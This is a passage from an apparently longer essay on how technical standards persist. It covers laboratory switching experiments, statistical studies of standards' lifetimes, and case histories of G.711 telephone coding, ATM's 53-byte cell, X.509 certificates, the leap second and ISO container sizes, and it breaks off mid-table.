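Testing Farrell and Saloner's model, in which firms don't know what other firms want, requires a different kind of experiment. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin (2016) paired students and gave each a private number between 0 and 10 for how much they liked a new platform. If both players stayed on the old platform, each earned 7. If both moved, each earned their own number plus 2, so anyone with a number above 5 wanted both to move. A player who moved alone earned only their number, and the player left behind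 earned 5. The game had two stages, and a player who moved in the first could not go back.

Players with numbers below 3 should never move, those between 3 and 6 should wait and follow if the other player leads, and those above 6 should lead. A player with exactly 6 does equally well by leading or waiting. Leading gives a 70 percent chance that the other player will also move, for a payoff of 8, and a 30 percent chance of moving alone, for a payoff of 6, which averages 7.4. Waiting gives a 40 percent chance that the other player will lead, again for 8, and a 60 percent chance that neither will move, for 7, which also averages 7.4. If both players have numbers between 5 and 6, neither moves, although both want to.

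The students followed much as the model predicts. Those in the middle range moved about 90 percent of the time when the other player had led, and stayed more than 90 percent of the time when the other player had not.

Players were too reluctant to lead. In a second version of the game, a player who moved alone earned only half the number, which raised the dividing line to 7.3. Players with high numbers should still have led every time. In the original version, players with numbers above 7, who would rather move alone than have both stay, led 92 percent of the time. In the harsher version, players with equally high numbers led only 71 percent of the time. If everyone followed the model, the harsher payoffs would leave only about 5 percent of pairs stuck despite both wanting to move, compared with 1 percent in the original version. The students' caution left more pairs stuck than that.

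In another version, each player could first announce a choice without being bound by it. This raised earnings from 89 to 95 percent of the maximum among pairs who wanted the same thing. That estimate depends on a single session of 20 people, but it supports Farrell and Saloner's case for committees, at least where the members' interests agree. Heggedal and colleagues also calculated the effect of subsidies, but did not test them on students. They found that rewarding a successful joint move and compensating a leader whom the other player did not follow would be equally effective per unit spent, and that each unit would raise the players' earnings by less than one unit.

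People's willingness to follow may depend on what they are unsure about. The students knew what each platform was worth to them but not what it was worth to their partner. Heggedal and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Brindisi, Çelen and Hyndman (2014), in which players were unsure about underlying conditions that affected everyone, and one player's move had much less influence on the other. With a young technology, firms are often unsure whether the new standard is any good, so a pioneer may attract fewer followers than the 90 percent figure suggests.

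### When joining costs money

*Adoption of a new payment method* (Arifovic, Duffy and Jiang, 2023) comes closest of these experiments to modelling the cost of new equipment. Seven buyers and seven sellers traded in 20 successive markets. Both sides saved money on every sale made with the new method, but a seller had to pay a fixed fee to accept it. Buyers had to decide in advance how to divide their money between the old and new methods, and could not trade if they had money left only in the new one and met a seller who refused it.

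Everyone soon adopted the new method when the fee was low, but sellers gradually learned to refuse the method when the fee was high enough. In the model behind the experiment, the combined savings of buyers and sellers always cover the fee, so universal adoption is worthwhile for the market as a whole. But if the fee is larger than the sellers' own savings, sellers lose money while buyers benefit. A better standard can therefore fail even when everyone knows it is better, because one side pays for the change. Adoption was easier to reverse in the experiment than in a real conversion, since sellers paid the fee afresh in each market and could drop the new method in the next one.

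### From student groups to standards bodies

A group of four can switch quickly because one player who tries the better platform moves a quarter of the market. Moving the same share of ICAO's member states would take 48 countries. Experiments on social conventions have used larger groups. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes one by Centola and colleagues (2018) with 194 participants in ten groups, where a committed minority of about 25 percent was enough to overturn an established convention. Other studies have put the necessary share between 3.5 and 40 percent, so there is no reason to expect the threshold among ISO's members to be a quarter. The minority in such an experiment also pushes for the change regardless of what it earns, which few companies would do for long.

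Laboratory experiments also remove some of people's ordinary attachment to what is familiar. Heggedal and colleagues asked their students to choose between a circle and a square, because words such as "incumbent technology" might have biased them. This tests the model more cleanly, but real engineers know which system is theirs. *Why the QWERTY phenomenon is not just in the theorists’ minds* argues that earlier studies rejected the QWERTY effect because they left out this bias towards the status quo.

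A more serious omission is investment in equipment that can't be recovered after a switch. A student who switches platforms gives up no equipment, and a mistake costs a few points out of total earnings of about 200 kroner. A port that buys the wrong cranes may have to keep using them for decades. Also, no player represented a government, with domestic manufacturers to protect and the power to write its preferred standard into law.

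These differences all make switching easier in the laboratory than outside it, but others make it harder. Heggedal and Helland's players were not allowed to speak to each other, whereas delegates to a standards committee may talk for years before anyone buys anything. No player in any of these experiments could set a date for the whole group to switch, as international bodies have sometimes done. If players had agreed on a date and everyone had believed it, they would have had no reason to wait for someone else to lead. A date would not have helped the sellers who refused the new payment method, since they would still have had to pay the fee.

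## Statistics on how long standards last

Standards bodies' catalogues offer evidence from outside the laboratory, because they record when each document was published and, if it is no longer valid, when it was withdrawn. Since the 2000s a few researchers have used these dates to calculate how long standards last. *The Dynamics of Standards* (Egyedi and Blind, 2008) collects early work on the subject, including a chapter by Tineke Egyedi and Petra Heijnen on the stability of information technology standards.

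### Counting the standards still in force

Averaging the lives of withdrawn standards can greatly understate how long standards last, because it leaves out those still in force. Suppose a body issues ten standards in 2000 and withdraws four of them, after two, three, four and five years. In 2010 the average life of the withdrawn standards is 3.5 years, although the other six have already lasted ten. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, avoids this problem by calculating what share of the standards in force at the start of each year end during that year. It counts a standard still in force in every year it has lasted so far, without requiring a guess about when it will end.

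The same problem arises with real data. In *Essential Patents and Standard Dynamics*, Baron, Blind and Pohlmann (2011) studied 6,296 formal information and communication standards from the ITU, ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), European bodies and the IEEE, an engineers' association. They followed 18,476 versions of these standards, issued between 1990 and 2006, until 2010. The withdrawn versions had lasted 3.5 years on average, but Baron and colleagues warned that this average was uninformative because about 7,400 versions, or 40 percent, were still in force.

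Estimated survival differs widely between standards bodies. Fewer than half of the versions from the joint ISO/IEC committee on information technology lasted more than three years, compared with well over 90 percent of those from the ITU's telecommunication arm. The count excludes amendments, so a body that amends its standards looks more stable than one that issues a new edition for each change. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains, so the figures don't show that the ITU's technical choices are more durable.

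### Upgrades and replacements

A version of a standard can end through an upgrade or a replacement. In an upgrade, a new version of the same standard takes its place, usually adding features and leaving old equipment usable. In a replacement, a different standard takes over, and users may have to buy new equipment. Replacement is much closer to what economists mean by switching.

Baron and colleagues found that about a quarter of the standards in their 2011 sample ended within three years of release. After that the risk of replacement fell to almost nothing, except at ISO and the IEEE, where it continued for up to 15 years. A falling risk of replacement is weak evidence of lock-in, because it can arise in more than one way. A growing installed base would produce it, since each year of use makes a standard harder to abandon. A mixture of good and bad standards would also produce it, if committees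 get rid of the bad ones early and the good ones remain.

The study was mainly about patents. A patent is essential to a standard if nobody can follow the standard without using the patented invention. The patent's owner can earn royalties for as long as people use the standard, and so has a reason to keep the standard up to date and to oppose any successor that doesn't use the invention. Companies had declared essential patents for almost 700 of the standards.

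Standards with patents differ from those without in other ways, such as length (an average of 106 pages versus 55), so comparing the two groups directly would be unfair. Baron and colleagues therefore used each standard's length, technical field, issuing body and other recorded features to estimate how likely it was to contain patents. They then paired each standard that had patents with one that had none but was about equally likely to have them, and dropped those without a close enough match. After matching, the two groups no longer differed significantly in any recorded feature.

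Matching can't remove differences that the catalogue doesn't record, and the most important of these is probably commercial value. A standard used in every mobile phone will attract patents, but also engineers who want to improve it and users who don't want to lose it, so it might be upgraded often and replaced rarely even if nobody had patented anything. The declarations are also imperfect, because companies make them and no one checks that the patents are essential.

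In the matched comparison, 50 of the standards with patents were replaced, compared with about 67 expected if patents made no difference. A second analysis, which counted each patent only from the date of its declaration, also linked patents to fewer replacements, but the result was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the model. The two analyses disagreed about upgrades. Versions with patents lasted longer than their matches in the first, but each additional patent slightly hastened the next version in the second.

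The results were stronger in a later draft, in which Baron, Pohlmann and Blind analysed 3,551 standards. Versions with patents gave way to new ones more than 40 percent faster than versions without, while the standards themselves were replaced at a rate 60 percent lower. By the draft's estimates, versions turned over about twice as fast when one company held all the declared patents as when there were none, but only slightly faster when the patents were scattered among many companies. Most of the difference in replacement rates must have a cause other than frequent upgrades keeping standards up to date, because taking upgrades into account reduced the 60 percent figure only to about 56 percent.

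In the 2011 data, the gap between the two groups opened in the first few years and did not widen afterwards. This looks more like protection from premature replacement (the "excess momentum" in Farrell and Saloner's models) than like lock-in, though patent owners may still be blocking better successors. The published article (Baron, Pohlmann and Blind, 2016) reported the same general pattern and described the link between patents and upgrades as a correlation.

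The later draft also has more direct evidence about the installed base, from citations between standards. Users of a standard also depend on the standards it cites, so the number of citations a standard receives is a rough measure of how much people have built on it. Each doubling of that number went with a replacement rate about 15 percent lower and somewhat faster upgrades. Committees apparently keep improving a standard that others rely on, but hesitate to abandon it. Importance could again explain part of this, since engineers cite the standards they expect to last.

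### What counts as a replacement

The two drafts define "replacement" differently. In the 2011 draft, it meant that another standard took over, and a withdrawal with no successor was a separate category. In the later draft, a standard counts as replaced when its publisher withdraws it without a direct successor. Baron and colleagues defended this definition partly with interviews, in which people who work on standards said that an essential change of technology leads to a new standard and the withdrawal of the old one. The review rules of CEN, one of the European bodies in the sample, offer some support. Under its *Review of European Standards*, committees should not withdraw a standard without replacement unless the technology is obsolete. But people may stop using an obsolete technology without switching to another.

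The results depend heavily on the definition and sample used. The later draft covered only technical fields in which at least one standard had patents, and it excluded more kinds of document. Only 367 of its 3,551 standards, about 10 percent, ended between 1988 and 2010, whereas a quarter of those in the earlier sample ended within three years. The 60 percent figure therefore compares groups within one sample and is weak evidence of how often standards are replaced in general.

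### What shortens or lengthens a standard's life

Factors other than patents also affect how long standards last. *Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards* (Blind, 2008) found that faster technological change shortens standards' lives and that survival also varies by country. References to international standards were associated with shorter lives in telecommunications but longer ones in information technology. Blind advised standards bodies to adapt their maintenance to each technology while harmonising their procedures internationally.

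The largest later study, *Determinants of survival ratio for de jure standards* (Tamura, 2018), covers fields beyond computing. It analysed 14,148 Japanese national standards, of which 4,508 had been withdrawn by 2014. The average age of all the standards, measured at withdrawal or in 2014 if still in force, was about 30 years. Most were still in force, so their full lives will be longer. Part of the difference from the 3.5 years above arises because Tamura measured the whole life of a standard through all its amendments and included slow-moving fields such as steel and ceramics.

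The table compares the yearly rate of withdrawal in several fields with the rate in civil engineering. A figure of 2 means a standard still in force was twice as likely to be withdrawn in any given year as one in civil engineering.

| Field | Withdrawal rate (civil engineering = 1) |
|---|---|
| Automotive engineering | 0.44 |
| Iron and steel | 0.50 |
| Mechanical engineering | 0.69 |
| Electronic and electrical engineering | 1.16 |
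| AI-related engineering | 1.72 |
| Information processing | 1.85 |
| Management systems | 2.13 |

It is easy to read too much into the figure for AI. Tamura created the category by searching titles, and found 105 standards on subjects such as image processing and databases, all from before 2009. Nearly all of them came from the information processing group, and their withdrawal rate is statistically indistinguishable from that group's. The figure for management also rests on few standards, roughly 70.

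Legal use had by far the largest effect. Standards cited in Japanese law were withdrawn at less than 3 percent of the rate of otherwise similar standards. This fits the idea that a standard becomes hard to remove once laws depend on it, but the effect is suspiciously large. Officials may choose to cite standards that already look permanent. And if the database lists only citations currently in force, a withdrawn standard may have lost its citation when the law was updated, which would exaggerate the effect. Japanese standards that referred to international ones were withdrawn at about a third of the rate of the others, which agrees with Blind's result for information technology but not with his result for telecommunications.

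An earlier paper, *Empirical Analysis* (Tamura 2017), covered only withdrawn Japanese standards, 4,483 in all, and found that measurement standards had shorter lives than production standards. The later study, which also included surviving standards, found the opposite, with production standards withdrawn 1.6 times as fast as measurement standards. Leaving out surviving standards may explain some or all of the difference, but the two papers also used different statistical methods.

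The 2017 paper also found that amended standards had lasted about 17 years longer than others, and Tamura concluded that amendment prolongs a standard's life. It may, but a standard that lasts forty years also has more chances to be amended than one withdrawn after five, and this must account for some of the 17-year difference.

### Documents and technical choices

A more basic problem with all these studies is that they count documents. For example, the international standard for MPEG-2 video got a new edition in 2000 that incorporated earlier corrections and amendments. In the data, the 1996 version lasted four years. But equipment built to the new edition worked with everything built to the old one, so the technical choice had not changed.

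Conversely, a committee may withdraw a standard and copy its main dimensions into a new one with a different number, which the data would record as a replacement. Standards bodies may also withdraw a standard long after it falls out of use, because they seldom withdraw one generation of technology as soon as the next appears. When a CEN committee reviews a standard and confirms it, no new edition appears, so the committee may have recently decided to keep a text that has an old date.

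The technical choices in the ISO/IEC committee's standards could therefore last for decades even though each version is short-lived. Baron and colleagues assumed that upgrades add to a standard without removing anything, which is often true, but they did not compare the texts. Their data also cover at most twenty years, too short a period to show whether a choice lasts as long as the QWERTY layout has, and include many standards that were not the first on their subject.

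Larger databases now exist. The *StanDat Codebook* describes one that covers ISO standards from 1951 to 2023 and records each one's edition, length, status and dated stages of development. *Technology Standards and Standards Organizations* (Baron and Spulber, 2015) introduced another, with 629,438 documents from 598 organisations and more than 3.5 million references between them. Researchers could use these references to see how long later standards keep relying on an early one, which is closer to measuring an installed base. But neither database records whether a dimension or code in a standard's first edition remains in later editions.

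To measure how long technical choices last, someone would have to read the texts. A workable study might draw a few hundred first editions at random, list the main technical choices in each, and check every later edition to see whether each choice had stayed, become optional, changed in a compatible way or disappeared. It would also have to check successor standards with other numbers. Survival analysis would then work as before, but on choices instead of documents. Sales or inspection records could show whether people still followed the text. The random draw matters most, because a historian who starts from standards famous for lasting will find that early choices last.

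## Case histories from telecommunications: ITU

Twenty states founded the ITU's predecessor when they signed the International Telegraph Convention in Paris in May 1865, and some of their first choices lasted much longer than others. The convention provisionally adopted the Morse apparatus for international lines, but within three years a second conference, in Vienna, had admitted a rival machine that printed letters. The ITU still publishes Morse code, and added a signal for the @ sign in 2004. The convention also priced international telegrams in French francs, which were then a fixed weight of gold. The ITU's constitution still lists the gold franc as one of two units in which countries may settle their accounts, long after France stopped minting it. The unit survives only because nobody has much reason to remove it. Keeping it takes almost no work, since the ITU converts gold francs at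 a fixed rate (3.061 to the International Monetary Fund's own unit).

### Digital telephone speech

A digital telephone network sends speech as a stream of numbers, and both ends must encode and decode them by the same rules. The ITU set those rules in 1972 in Recommendation G.711. The equipment measures the height of the sound wave 8,000 times a second and sends each measurement as eight bits, or 64,000 bits a second in each direction.

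The sampling rate came from the older analogue network, which limited speech to frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz. Capturing a wave takes more than two samples per cycle, so 3,400 hertz needs more than 6,800 samples a second. A rate of 8,000 left a margin for imperfect filters.

Eight bits can distinguish only 256 levels. With even spacing, a quiet talker would use just a few of them and sound rough. G.711 therefore packs the levels closely near silence and spreads them out for loud sounds, where listeners notice errors less. One of its two coding laws, the μ-law, approximates this curve, in which x is the height of the wave and y is the position on the scale of levels, both between 0 and 1:

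y = ln(1 + 255x) / ln(256)

At x = 0.01, y is about 0.23, so the quietest 1 percent of the range gets 23 percent of the levels. Under the other law, the A-law, it gets 16 percent. Both laws work well, but a telephone produces distorted speech if it uses one law to decode a signal encoded with the other.

G.711, the ITU standard for encoding telephone speech digitally, includes two encoding methods, the μ-law and the A-law, because neither method's users would switch. North America and Japan used the μ-law, and the American company AT&T had run digital links between its exchanges since 1962. European telephone administrations had settled on the A-law. When a link joins countries with different laws, G.711 requires the link to carry the A-law and the μ-law country to do the conversion.

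That put only a small burden on the Americans, though it sounds like a clear defeat for them. A converter needs only a table of 256 entries and adds a little noise. The two sides also bundled calls differently, 24 to a line in North America and 30 in Europe, so a link between them needed conversion equipment in any case.

The sampling rate turned out to matter more. Much of the difference between an "s" and an "f" lies above the frequencies that G.711 can carry, which is why people spell out names on the telephone. In 1988 the ITU approved G.722, which carries frequencies up to 7,000 hertz. It uses the same 64,000 bits a second as G.711, but it needs new telephones at both ends and a path that delivers every bit unchanged. A converter between the two laws changes the bits and would garble a G.722 call, so the split of 1972 made G.722 harder to use across borders. Broadcasters adopted it for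 interviews, but most ordinary calls stayed on G.711.

In 2008 the ITU tried a less disruptive upgrade, G.711.1. It adds layers carrying the missing frequencies to ordinary G.711 speech, and equipment can remove those layers before passing the call to an old telephone. By then mobile networks had chosen a different wideband method, and G.711.1 seems to have been little used.

Internet calls don't have to use 8,000 samples a second. Each device sends a list of the coding methods it can decode, and the two pick one that appears on both lists. If the lists have nothing in common, the call fails. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most internet standards, prevented this for calls made from web browsers. Its *WebRTC Audio Codec and Processing Requirements* (Valin and Bran, 2016) requires every browser to support a modern method called Opus and both laws of G.711. Two browsers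 will normally use Opus, but a browser that calls a landline can fall back on G.711, which almost every telephone gateway supports.

Falling back to G.711 wastes some capacity. Internet calls usually carry 20 milliseconds of speech per packet, which takes 160 bytes in G.711, plus 40 bytes of addressing. That comes to 80,000 bits a second, while Opus at a typical setting uses 36,000 and sounds better. But a video call uses ten or twenty times as much as either, so nobody has a strong reason to drop G.711, and a browser maker that did would cut its users off from old equipment.

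The requirement still stands in 2026, and the edition of G.711 in force dates from 1988. The first-round choice has lasted 54 years, although it is no longer the only way to make a digital call and now serves as a fallback for when no other method works. It limited callers most between 1988 and the spread of internet and mobile calling, when a better method existed but few people could use it. It is unclear whether replacing the telephones earlier would have been worth the money.

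### The 53-byte cell

In the 1980s telephone companies wanted a single network for speech, video and computer data. They settled on Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM), which splits all traffic into short packets of equal length, called cells. Cells from many calls travel one after another on the same line. Each begins with a header containing a short label, which a switch looks up to find the outgoing line. Because all cells have the same length, fast and fairly simple hardware can switch them.

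The ITU's members had to agree on how many bytes of data each cell would carry. A telephone call produces 8 bytes of speech per millisecond, so the first byte in a cell has to wait while the rest of the cell fills up, and this delay makes echo on the line more noticeable. European delegations, with France prominent among them, wanted 32 bytes, so that calls within a fairly small country would not need echo-cancelling equipment. The Americans wanted 64 bytes, which would waste less capacity on headers. Their long-distance calls crossed a continent and needed echo cancellers anyway. In 1989 the delegates compromised on 48 bytes, plus a 5-byte header.

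The header therefore takes 5 of every 53 bytes, or 9.4 percent. Internet traffic loses more, because packets rarely fill a whole number of cells. A full-sized packet of 1,500 bytes, plus the 8 bytes that ATM adds to mark its end and detect errors, needs 31.4 cells, so it takes up 32. The table compares the three lengths, assuming the same header for each.

| Bytes of content per cell | Time to fill with speech | Header's share of the cell | Bytes sent for a 1,500-byte packet |
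|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 ms | 13.5% | 1,776 |
| 48 | 6 ms | 9.4% | 1,696 |
| 64 | 8 ms | 7.2% | 1,656 |

Most of ATM's waste came from using short cells, which both sides wanted. The American length would have saved only 40 bytes per packet, about 2.4 percent. Ethernet, the usual technology of office networks, needs about 1,538 bytes for the same packet, including the required gap before the next one. Engineers nevertheless often tell this story as a joke about committees, since 48 was nobody's first choice.

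Short cells made sense at the time. On a line of 1.5 million bits a second, a 1,500-byte packet takes 8 milliseconds to send, so speech waiting behind several of them would arrive late. On a line of 10 billion bits a second, the same packet takes about a millionth of a second. Faster lines removed the main reason for short cells within about fifteen years. This is close to the pattern Arthur thought most common, in which a choice suits its time and conditions then change.

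Nobody could lengthen the cell in response. The header had no length field, and manufacturers had built every switch for 53-byte cells, so a longer cell would have amounted to a new technology. The installed base grew as telephone companies put ATM into their backbone networks in the 1990s, and then into ADSL broadband lines and the first third-generation mobile networks. A household whose ADSL line ran at 8 million bits a second could receive at most about 7.1 million bits of internet data a second, because cell overhead took up the rest.

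Operators dropped ATM for internet routers and Ethernet, which cost less and had become fast enough to carry speech well. Many probably made the change when they needed more capacity anyway, which would have limited the extra cost. The newer VDSL2 broadband lines generally don't use ATM cells. In 2026 ATM survives mainly on ageing ADSL lines and in other equipment that operators have not yet retired.

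The 48-byte cell stayed the same in every edition of the standard because it could not be changed. A catalogue of standards would make it look like a great success, even though users who wanted something else had to abandon it altogether. A network of fixed-length cells has to fix a length, so the delegates did not over-specify in the usual sense. Their mistake, if it was one, was to base that length on the line speeds of the 1980s when the design had no way to extend it later.

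### The certificate behind secure websites

A browser that connects to a bank receives an encryption key and must confirm that the key belongs to the bank. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular party holds a particular key. The signature comes from a certification authority, a company or agency whose own key the browser already has.

The ITU published the format for these certificates as Recommendation X.509 in 1988, before the web existed. It was meant to control access to a planned worldwide directory of people and organisations, part of the OSI family of network standards. The directory never took the form its designers imagined, but the certificate format remained in use.

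The first version of X.509 gave certificates a short, fixed list of fields, such as the holder's name, the key and the dates of validity. Names followed the directory's hierarchy of country, organisation and person. Certificates had no proper place for an email or web address, and could not indicate whether the holder was an ordinary user or an authority entitled to sign certificates for others. A second version, in 1993, added two fields to distinguish holders with the same name, but almost nobody used them. Around the same time, the IETF tried to use X.509 to secure email and found that it needed several more fields.

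The designers could have added those fields and stopped. Instead, version 3, which they completed in 1996, allows an open-ended list of extensions. Each extension has three parts:

- a number that identifies what kind of extension it is, which any organisation can define without asking the ITU
- a flag that marks it as critical or not
- the content itself.

Software that finds an unfamiliar extension in a certificate may ignore it unless it is marked critical, in which case the software must reject the whole certificate. An authority that adds a new feature can therefore mark it critical if ignoring it would be dangerous, and otherwise let old software carry on without it.

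This let the web use a format designed for something else. One extension lists the web addresses that a certificate covers, and another marks whether the holder is an authority. The mechanism also met a need nobody had foreseen in 1996. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google's engineers then designed public logs in which anyone could look for false certificates. A new extension carries the receipts from these logs, and browsers that did not support the logs ignored it. Google's Chrome browser has required the receipts for new certificates since 2018. Version 3 is still current after thirty years.

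This flexibility has made it hard to write software that checks certificates correctly. In *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, Brubaker and colleagues (2014) randomly recombined parts of real certificates to produce millions of strange ones. They ran these through widely used security programs and found 208 disagreements, in which one program accepted a certificate that another rejected. Two of the programs let anyone with a valid version 1 certificate act as an authority and issue false certificates for any website. Version 1, published in 1988, had no field to rule this out, and the omission was still causing security holes in 2014.

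Some of the trouble comes from ASN.1, the general-purpose notation in which the ITU defined the format. A piece of text in a certificate begins with its length, so it can contain a zero byte, which many programs treat as the end of the text. In 2009 the security researchers Dan Kaminsky and Moxie Marlinspike each showed how to exploit the mismatch. An attacker could request a certificate for a name made up of a bank's address, a zero byte and a domain the attacker owned. The authority would check who owned the domain at the end and approve the request, but a browser would stop reading at the zero byte and accept the certificate as the bank's.

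Old practices have also been slow to disappear. Before the extension for web addresses was common, certificate authorities put the address in a field meant for a person's name. The IETF discouraged this in 2000, but Chrome kept accepting certificates that relied on that field until 2017 because sites and company networks still used them. An extension point makes it easy to add a better method, but someone still has to do the work of removing the old one.

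The format is not to blame for all of this, since any certificate system for the whole web would need names, limits and ways to add features. The IETF published a simpler alternative called SPKI in 1999, but it attracted few users, so nobody knows what problems it would have developed at the same scale. Reusing X.509 meant the web did not have to agree on a new format, but it also entrenched the old one. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off for people now writing AI rules, who can keep things simpler by copying existing rules but entrench those rules by doing so.

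Secure websites still depend on X.509 in 2026, and its next large change is already under way. Signatures that resist quantum computers are much bigger than today's. One new American standard signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common current type, and a browser receives several signatures per connection. In October 2025 the internet company Cloudflare announced a trial with Chrome of a design that replaces most of these signatures with a short proof that the certificate appears in a public log. The draft specification describes the result as a new form of X.509 certificate, so the redesign would upgrade X.509 rather than replace it.

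Certificates also expire, which makes them easier to change than telephones. In March 2026 browser makers and certificate authorities cut the maximum life of a new website certificate from 398 days to 200, and they plan to reach 47 days by 2029. Once that limit applies to every certificate in use, a new rule for issuing them will reach the whole web within two months, though the software that reads them can still take years to be updated.

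### The leap second

Atomic clocks keep Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which clocks around the world follow. The Earth's rotation is less regular, and its days differ from 86,400 seconds by a few milliseconds. The difference builds up, and after a very long time the Sun would be overhead at "midnight", according to UTS's *It's time-out for leap seconds*.

The ITU's radio committee dealt with this by limiting the gap between UTC and UT1, the time given by the Earth's rotation, to less than one second. Under the rule, which took effect in 1972, timekeepers add a second when the gap approaches 0.9 seconds, usually at the end of June or December. The clock then reads 23:59:60 before midnight. In *The Leap Second is History. Long Live the 'Leap Hour'*, Dickinson (2026) counts 27 of these leap seconds, the last at the end of 2016. The rule also allows timekeepers to remove a second, but they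 have never done so.

Such a tight limit made sense for sailors who worked out their position from the stars and a radio time signal. The Earth's surface moves about 460 metres per second at the equator, so an error of 0.9 seconds put a ship at most about 420 metres from where its navigator thought it was. Satellite navigation later removed most of the need for this limit. GPS, the American system, has never used leap seconds in its internal time.

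By then the rule had begun to cause trouble for computers. Many of them count every day as exactly 86,400 seconds, so they repeat a second when an extra one is added. A message may then appear to arrive before it was sent. At the leap second of 2016, a program at Cloudflare subtracted one time from another, got a negative number, which its programmers had assumed was impossible, and crashed. Dickinson also lists LinkedIn, Reddit and the airline Qantas among the organisations that had problems in 2012. *International timekeepers to vote on changing the leap second* (Gometz, 2026) quotes Judah Levine, a former physicist at the US standards institute NIST, as saying the arrangement has "always been a problem".

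Some companies stopped following the standard. Google, for example, "smears" the leap second by making every second slightly longer for 24 hours, from noon to noon. Its clocks never show 23:59:60, but they differ from official time by up to half a second during that period. Other companies smeared over different periods, so large users kept slightly different times even though the standard was meant to give everyone the same time.

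American officials raised the idea of ending leap seconds at the ITU around 2000, but its members could not agree for two decades. An ITU assembly put off a decision in 2012, and a treaty conference in 2015 put it off again until 2023. There were several reasons for this:

- Russia's satellite navigation system, unlike GPS, follows UTC and its leap seconds, so a change meant altering satellites and receivers.
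- Astronomers had written telescope software that assumed the gap would stay below a second.
- Britain's government wanted to keep official time close to the Sun.
- The ITU's treaty on radio defined UTC by referring to the committee's Recommendation, so a change to a nominally voluntary text had become a matter for a treaty conference.

Levine gave National Geographic a simpler explanation. There was "no obvious best solution", he said, or timekeepers would have adopted it years earlier. That is probably part of the reason, but the burden of a change also fell on a few organisations that knew exactly what they would have to rebuild, while the benefits were spread over everyone who runs a computer.

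The General Conference on Weights and Measures, through which governments oversee the metric system, made the decision instead. It had adopted its own definition of UTC in 2018, and in 2022 it resolved that the limit "will be increased in, or before, 2035". *Resolution 4*, published by the BIPM, the conference's permanent office near Paris, asked experts to consult the ITU and propose a new limit that would keep UTC continuous for at least a century. Russia had asked for more time. An ITU text that takes account of the 2022 decision foresaw a transition of up to 15 years.

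Waiting then became riskier because the Earth's rotation had sped up so much since 2016 that timekeepers might have to remove a second, called a negative leap second, for the first time. Seconds had been added 27 times, so programmers had been able to find out what went wrong, but they had no such experience with removing one. Patrizia Tavella, who directs BIPM's time department, told Gometz that waiting until 2035 carried a 30 percent risk of a negative leap second, and that the users she consulted thought even 10 percent was too high. The committee preparing the next conference wrote an earlier date into the draft resolution, in a decision published in March (BIPM, 2026).

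*No more leap seconds! Timekeeping is officially changing* (Whitt, 2026) reports that the conference adopted the change on 15 October 2026. The new limit is one hour and takes effect on 20 May 2027, eight years before the deadline set in 2022. The first-round limit will have lasted 55 years. Governments argued for more than twenty of those years over whether to change it. Once they had agreed in principle, they set a date in less than five years.

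How long the new limit will last depends mainly on how fast the Earth's rotation slows. According to Dickinson, the day lengthens by 2.3 milliseconds per century over the long term. If days started at exactly 86,400 seconds and lengthened steadily at that rate, they would average 1.15 milliseconds too long over the next hundred years, which adds up to about 42 seconds over 36,525 days. The total grows with the square of the time, so it would reach an hour after a little more than 900 years. The real rotation is too erratic for a precise forecast, but a one-hour limit would clearly last far longer than the century that the conference had asked for. A one-minute limit might only just have met that request.

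The change will still cause some difficulties. The code in which radio stations broadcast the gap between UTC and UT1 has room only for values below a second, and anyone whose software relies on the old limit must now get the figure from elsewhere. Eclipse paths will be no harder to predict, because astronomers already correct for the Earth's rotation. The conference has not abolished adjustments altogether, but according to Whitt, timekeepers would consider changing the clocks again only once the gap has passed an hour. Programmers who have never seen a leap second would then have to deal with a much larger jump.

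## Case histories from industry and computing: ISO

Because ISO's standards are voluntary, shipowners, computer companies and factory managers could ignore its first standards. Most shipowners adopted its container sizes within a decade or so, but most computer buyers never adopted its network protocols.

### The shipping container

The American haulier Malcom McLean started modern container shipping in 1956, when a converted oil tanker carried his boxes from Newark to Houston. The boxes were 33 feet long because that length divided evenly into the space on the ship. A year later his company, which became Sea-Land, moved to 35 feet, the most that Pennsylvania allowed on its roads. Its rival Matson, which sailed between California and Hawaii, chose 24 feet to suit Hawaii's narrow roads.

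Each length made sense for the company that chose it. But the historian Marc Levinson points out that every line also had its own corner fittings, the parts a crane grips. A factory that packed its goods in one line's container could send them only on that line's ships, to the ports it served.

The US Navy feared having to supply a war with incompatible ships and containers, and at its urging American transport companies began to discuss a standard in 1958. According to the Australian National Maritime Museum's *Setting the standard* (2018), the Navy did not care about the details as long as all containers were the same size. The companies and agencies, however, disagreed about length. The government agency that subsidised shipbuilding wanted multiples of eight feet, while companies that carried military cargo wanted multiples of ten. A committee of the private American Standards Association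 first proposed six lengths, including 24 and 35 feet. In late 1959 the committee settled on 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet, which left the two companies with the most experience with non-standard containers.

ISO took up container standards in 1961. The European delegations disagreed among themselves, and the Hamburg businessman who chaired the group on sizes backed the American proposal. ISO published the result as ISO 668 in 1968. In the standard, a nominal 20-foot box is slightly short, at 6.058 metres, so two fit in the space of a 40-foot box (12.192 metres) with 76 millimetres to spare. A 35-foot box would leave an eighth of that space empty.

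Common sizes would have achieved little without a common way to lift the boxes. Every standard container has a steel casting at each of its eight corners, with holes for a crane's lifting gear or the locks on a lorry. The Maritime Executive's *Early Container Equipment* credits these castings with letting standard equipment handle containers anywhere in the world. McLean let everyone use his patents on the fittings for free. In 1967 ISO's engineers decided an earlier design was too weak and changed it, so owners had to weld new fittings onto thousands of containers, a correction that would have cost far more ten years later.

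ISO's choice of container lengths cost the two pioneering companies the most. Invention & Technology's *Evolution of a Box* reports that Sea-Land had to convert some of its ships because ISO left out the 35-foot container. The American government was also offering subsidies for ships that carried standard boxes, and in March 1968 the trade magazine Commercial Motor described a "tremendous commercial battle" in Washington over the subsidies. Neither company changed quickly. Sea-Land owned about 27,000 containers by the end of the 1960s, and the large ships it ordered next still carried mostly 35-foot ones.

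Some of the dimensions in the first standard have survived untouched, while ISO has added to others.

| Feature | 1968 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 8 ft | None |
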